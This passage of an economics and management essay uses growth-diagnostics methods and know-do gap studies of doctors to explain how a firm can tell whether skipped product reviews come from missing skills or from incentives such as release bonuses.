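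A firm whose staff have had little training may be in El Salvador's position. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out four signs that a lack of skills is holding back a country's growth. Each has a rough counterpart in a firm with missing reviews.

| Sign that a country lacks skills | Counterpart in the firm |
|---|---|
| Employers pay a high premium for skilled workers | Managers compete for leads who can review |
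| Growth responds when skills increase | Reviews increase after training |
| Employers find ways round the shortage | Leads ask colleagues for help or write their own guides |
| Industries that need few skills do better | Leads complete simple reviews and skip difficult ones |

The comparison of industries is called "camels and hippos", because animals that need little water do better in a desert. If the release bonus were the obstacle, leads would instead skip even simple reviews that delayed a release, but complete difficult ones that didn't. They would also find clever ways around the checks, as Wells Fargo's bankers did when they replaced customers' telephone numbers.

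Signs of a binding constraint can be misleading. Santos and Hani warn that people may have little schooling because employers don't want skilled workers, which leaves less reason to study. In Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, workers averaged 2.2 fewer years of schooling than Mexican workers as a whole. But they also earned about 36% less than workers elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and worse schools did not explain most of that gap. More schooling alone would therefore have left their pay well below that of workers elsewhere.

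Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that the method rarely produces priorities in practice, because analysts can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. This resembles the objection about incentives. Comparing constraints helps, as it did for Brazil and El Salvador, but nobody can randomly assign reforms to a country's economy and repeat the same decade to compare the results, whereas a firm can at least try different remedies on different teams.

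### Whether people could do it if they had to

Mager and Pipe (1984), in *Analyzing Performance Problems*, offer managers a simpler starting point. Their best-known question is whether people could do the task if their lives depended on it. If not, the manager asks whether they once could. People who have never been able to do the task need training, those who have lost the skill through disuse need practice, and those who do the task often but badly need feedback.

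If people could do the task, the manager looks at the consequences. UNHCR's *Performance Analysis Flowchart*, the UN refugee agency's version of the method, asks whether people are "punished for doing it well" or "rewarded for doing it poorly". The manager also asks whether doing the task well makes any difference to them, and whether something in their surroundings gets in the way. For the team lead, the penalty would be the bonus she loses by reviewing, and the remedy would be to remove that penalty.

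The question is hypothetical, and a manager who believes her staff are lazy or ignorant will probably answer it based on that belief. Researchers who study doctors have found a way to measure the answer instead of guessing.

### What doctors know and what they do

Researchers train actors to visit doctors with rehearsed symptoms. Later, an interviewer presents the same case to the same doctor openly, as a test. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of this method, reports that most studies find a *know-do gap*, meaning doctors do less for the actor than they recommend in the test. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, for example, village and township doctors handled 81% of test cases correctly, but only about 36% of the actors' visits.

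Das and Hammer (2005), in *Money for Nothing*, tested what doctors in Delhi knew and watched them with patients a month later. Private doctors, who charged a fee for each service, came closer to doing what they knew to do than public doctors on fixed salaries. Underqualified private doctors knew less than the public doctors but gave better care on average. Das and Hammer concluded that governments should focus more on changing public doctors' incentives than on training them.

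Doctors' ignorance can also be a serious problem. *The "Know-Do" gap in primary medical care* (Hammer, Das and Mohpal, 2016) compared doctors' performance on tests with their performance when actors visited them as patients. It covered asthma, a heart condition and childhood diarrhoea in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. The table covers doctors with an MBBS, India's standard medical degree.

| What the doctor recommended in the test | Cases | Cases in which the actor got the correct treatment |
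|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 115 | 25 (22%) |
| Too much treatment | 237 | 42 (18%) |
| Wrong treatment | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| All | 366 | 68 (19%) |

These doctors recommended the correct treatment in only 31% of test cases, so many lacked knowledge. But those who passed the test treated actors correctly only slightly more often than those who recommended too much treatment. Among providers without the degree, knowledge seemed to matter more. Hammer and colleagues estimated that knowing the right treatment raised the chance of giving it by about 40 percentage points, though they found it hard to establish what a provider knew.

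A doctor who knows more may also differ in other ways, such as motivation. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* by sending actors posing as patients to doctors in rural India who worked in both a public clinic and a private practice. The same doctors did better in their private practices on every measure of quality, and a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Payoffs are a plausible explanation, although the public clinics may also have been busier or worse equipped.

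However, private practice does not close the gap between what providers know and what they do. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (*Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing*, 2025) studied how Indian providers treated childhood diarrhoea, which rarely calls for antibiotics. When there was no sign of a bacterial infection, 70% of providers still prescribed antibiotics, as did 62% of those who knew antibiotics were inappropriate. An obvious suspicion is that providers profited from selling the drugs.

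*Provider misperceptions, not knowledge or profit, drive inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in India* (LoJacono and Hopper, 2025) tested this suspicion with 2,282 private providers in 253 towns. Removing the profit on the sale had no meaningful effect on antibiotic use. When the actor instead said he preferred oral rehydration salts, the standard treatment, antibiotic use fell by 17 percentage points. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea*, an earlier report on rehydration salts in India, found that a stated preference raised prescribing of the salts by 27 percentage points and keeping them in stock raised it by 7, while removing the profit made no difference on average.

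Providers seem to have been responding to a payoff they misjudged. They thought patients wanted antibiotics, but in a separate experiment, 1,189 caregivers did not prefer providers who gave them. Correcting this belief would be a process fix, because it would leave the providers' real payoffs unchanged. It might work where more medical training would not, although the experiments tested the effect of a patient speaking up, not of a campaign to inform providers.

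These results are compatible with the evidence from Delhi. A fee may encourage a doctor to spend longer with a patient but not to withhold a medicine she thinks the patient wants. Das and colleagues found that providers who charged more gave correct treatment more often, but also more unnecessary treatment. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, which covers three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, notes that paying clinics and staff for performance has improved care in some settings but not all. A know-do gap therefore rules out ignorance as the main obstacle, but it doesn't show which payoff needs to change.

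### Five tests for a firm

A firm can use the same reasoning to find out why its teams skip reviews. It makes sense to test ability first, because the results of later tests are hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the teams can do the reviews.

| Test | Result if people lack ability | Result if payoffs are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask teams to perform a review under test | Most fail | Most pass, though few do it at work |
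| Compare equally trained units with different payoffs | They comply about equally | Units that lose less by complying do better |
| Offer a small one-off payment | Little changes | Teams that skipped reviews start doing them |
| Compare compliance records with outcomes | Both improve once people learn the task | Records improve but outcomes don't |
| Follow the failure after each new procedure | It stays low among people who have learned the task | It returns among people who know the task |

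### Ability under test

Suppose 90% of a firm's teams can perform a review in a test, but only 25% perform it in practice, all of them able teams. About 28% of able teams therefore comply (25/90). If training made the other 10% able and they complied at the same rate, compliance across the firm would rise from 25% to 28%, a gain of about 3 percentage points. Write a for the share of teams that are able and c for the share that comply. The gain is then

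c/a − c.

| Teams able to review | Compliance now | Compliance if all were able | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 28% | 3 points |
| 60% | 25% | 42% | 17 points |
| 30% | 25% | 83% | 58 points |

In the firm where 90% of teams know how to do the reviews, training the rest would raise compliance by only 10 percentage points, even if every newly trained team complied. Getting all the teams that already know how to comply would raise it by 65. Training could add more than 10 points if it also made reviews quicker for those teams.

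The figures from Madhya Pradesh lead to a similar conclusion. If every doctor with an MBBS had known the correct treatment and given it as often as those who passed the test, the rate of correct treatment would have risen from 19% to 22%. Wagner and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge would cut antibiotic prescribing by 6 percentage points, compared with 30 if providers acted on what they already knew.

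Training might do more for the community health workers in *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, a study from Ethiopia. Only 36% had good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia, and 20% checked for them. If everyone who checked had good knowledge, then more than half of the workers with good knowledge checked, so teaching the workers who lacked it could considerably raise the share who check.

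A test can overstate what people can do at work, where they may lack time or equipment. *The Three-Gap Model of Health Worker Performance*, by Ibnat, Leonard and colleagues, therefore separates what health workers know, what they have the means to do and what they actually do. A nurse who knows that a child needs oxygen but has none would pass a written test, and paying her more wouldn't help the child.

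Watching people at work avoids some of this problem. Leonard and Masatu (2010) used the fact that doctors in Tanzania changed their behaviour when a researcher came to observe them. The difference between the doctors' best and usual performance showed how much better they could do with their existing knowledge and equipment. Some organisations kept this difference small, which suggests that it depends partly on how an organisation motivates its doctors.

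A test can also understate ability. In the Ethiopian study, 32% of health workers named blood in the stool as something to check for in a child with diarrhoea, but 43% checked for it. That difference could be due to chance. People may also fail a test because nobody has rewarded them for learning the skill. Training would then help for a while, but new staff would have no more reason to learn it than their predecessors had.

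### Units with different payoffs

If most teams pass the test, the firm can look for units with the same training but different payoffs. One division might pay a bonus for meeting release dates while another pays a fixed salary. If the bonus is the obstacle, leads on a fixed salary should review more often than leads who can earn the bonus.

They might also do so because they are more conscientious. Leonard and Masatu (2010) found in *Professionalism and the know‐do gap* that about 20% of 80 practitioners in the Arusha region of Tanzania gave high-quality care even where nothing rewarded it. Almost half of these practitioners worked in the public sector. A division with many such people would do well under almost any bonus rule, so we could learn little about the rule from its good results.

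Following the same people between divisions is safer, much as the Indian study followed doctors between clinics. Suppose leads who move from the bonus to the salary go from reviewing 25% of products to 70%, while leads who move the other way drop from 70% to 25%. Growing experience cannot explain both changes. The firm should still check what else differs between the divisions, including rules that limit how staff can use their time, since such rules can substitute for rewards.

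If the divisions review equally often, the payoffs may differ only on paper. A division can have a penalty for skipping reviews, but its managers may never impose it.

### A small one-off payment

The firm can run a cheap test modelled on the bonus that persuaded cutters in Sialkot to demonstrate the new die. It offers some leads a payment for each genuine review over the next few weeks and changes nothing else. A trained lead loses 6 by reviewing, so a payment of 7 leaves her 1 better off and she reviews. If a lead reviews, the firm knows that she is able to and roughly how much it takes to make her willing.

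If the payment offered were 5, the trained lead would still lose 1 by doing the review, so she would skip it, and her manager might wrongly conclude that she didn't know how to do it. An untrained lead, who loses 8 by doing the review, would turn down 7 but accept 9. Trying several amounts is therefore better than relying on one refusal.

A positive response can mislead too. People may use the payment to acquire the ability they lacked, for example by paying a colleague to teach them, so the firm needs to test ability first. They may also respond because the offer shows that managers care about reviews. To separate this from the effect of the money, the firm can send other teams an equally emphatic message without a payment. It also has to check that the reviews are real, because people may sign off without reviewing anything to collect the payment.

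Even a clean result is evidence about only a few weeks. Leads may be willing to work late for a month but not for a year, and a permanent payment could change how they divide their time between reviews and other work. The firm still has to design a remedy for the obstacle the trial identifies.

### Records that improve while outcomes don't

After a firm introduces a sign-off form, the share of products signed off may rise from 25% to 98% while faults reaching customers stay the same. People evidently had a reason to fill in the form, but perhaps not to do the work it was meant to record.

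Other explanations are possible, though. The teams may be doing every review properly, but the reviews may be designed to catch the wrong faults. Or the reviews may work, but too few products have gone out for the benefit to show. Suppose genuine reviews cut the share of products with a serious fault from 12% to 8%. If the firm compares 100 products from before the reviews with 100 from after, the later batch has about a one-in-five chance of having at least as many faulty products as the earlier one.

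The firm can distinguish these cases by checking a sample of reviews for traces of the work. If the traces are missing, the teams are signing without reviewing. If the traces are there but faults still don't become less common across a large number of products, the firm needs a better review, and a larger bonus for doing the current one would waste money.

### A failure that keeps coming back

If a failure returns after a training course and again after each of two checklists, the remedies have probably all left the same obstacle in place. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms tend to act after an unusually bad period. Suppose a firm averages 10 faults a month and introduces a new procedure after a month with 16. The next month will probably be closer to 10 anyway, so even a useless procedure will seem to work. After the next bad month, the failure will seem to have returned.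 Comparing averages over a year or more reduces this problem.

Staff turnover can produce the same pattern when the obstacle really is ability. The cotton mills near Mumbai often dropped good practices after a new manager arrived. The firm should check who is failing. If most failures come from new staff, it may need to repeat the training, whereas failures by people who have passed the test suggest an incentive problem.

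Sometimes the first remedy works, and then a different constraint binds. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew very quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. In their view, its weak institutions became a more serious obstacle as the economy grew. Similarly, a firm that excuses delays may get reviews from its trained leads and then find that the others lack the skill to do them, but going back to the old bonus rule would be a mistake.

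### When the obstacle is whoever chooses the remedy

The managers who choose a remedy may also know what is wrong but stand to lose by saying so. A firm can start by asking them, separately and anonymously, what causes the failure and what they would change if someone else had to announce it. If most blame the bonus in private but propose training in meetings, more analysis is unlikely to change their proposals. At Wells Fargo, a task force's memo to the division's head left out the advice to reduce or abolish the sales goals.

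Anonymous answers are not conclusive, because managers may blame the bonus to excuse their own poor supervision. Their answers are stronger evidence if they include details that someone can check, such as which releases went ahead without a review and what the bonus on each was worth.

Comparing proposals from people with different stakes also helps. A manager who is about to retire has less to fear from angry colleagues than one who hopes for promotion. If retiring managers often propose new bonus rules and ambitious ones almost never do, their personal stakes are a likely reason for the difference. But retiring managers also have less reason to worry about long-term consequences, so their proposals aren't necessarily better.

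The payment test also works here. The head of operations who gained 3 by proposing a review procedure and lost 3 by proposing new bonus rules would need more than 6 in extra credit to switch. The chief executive could offer her that credit for a trial of new bonus rules in one division. If she produces a workable plan within days, she probably understood the problem all along. If she has no idea where to start, she may need help designing incentives.

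Another sign is what the proposer offers as evidence of success. Before the firm adopts a procedure, the chief executive can ask the proposer how many faults she expects in a year's time and what result would lead her to abandon it. Someone who gains mainly from launching the procedure would rather report how many people attended the training. But a cautious manager may also avoid making a prediction if she expects to be punished when it is wrong, so the firm has to avoid punishing wrong predictions made in good faith.

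Some managers propose training because it is all they have the authority to propose. The chief executive can check for this by asking the head of training what he would do if he also controlled bonuses. If he would change them, the firm should pass his diagnosis to whoever sets bonuses and hold that person responsible for the missing reviews.
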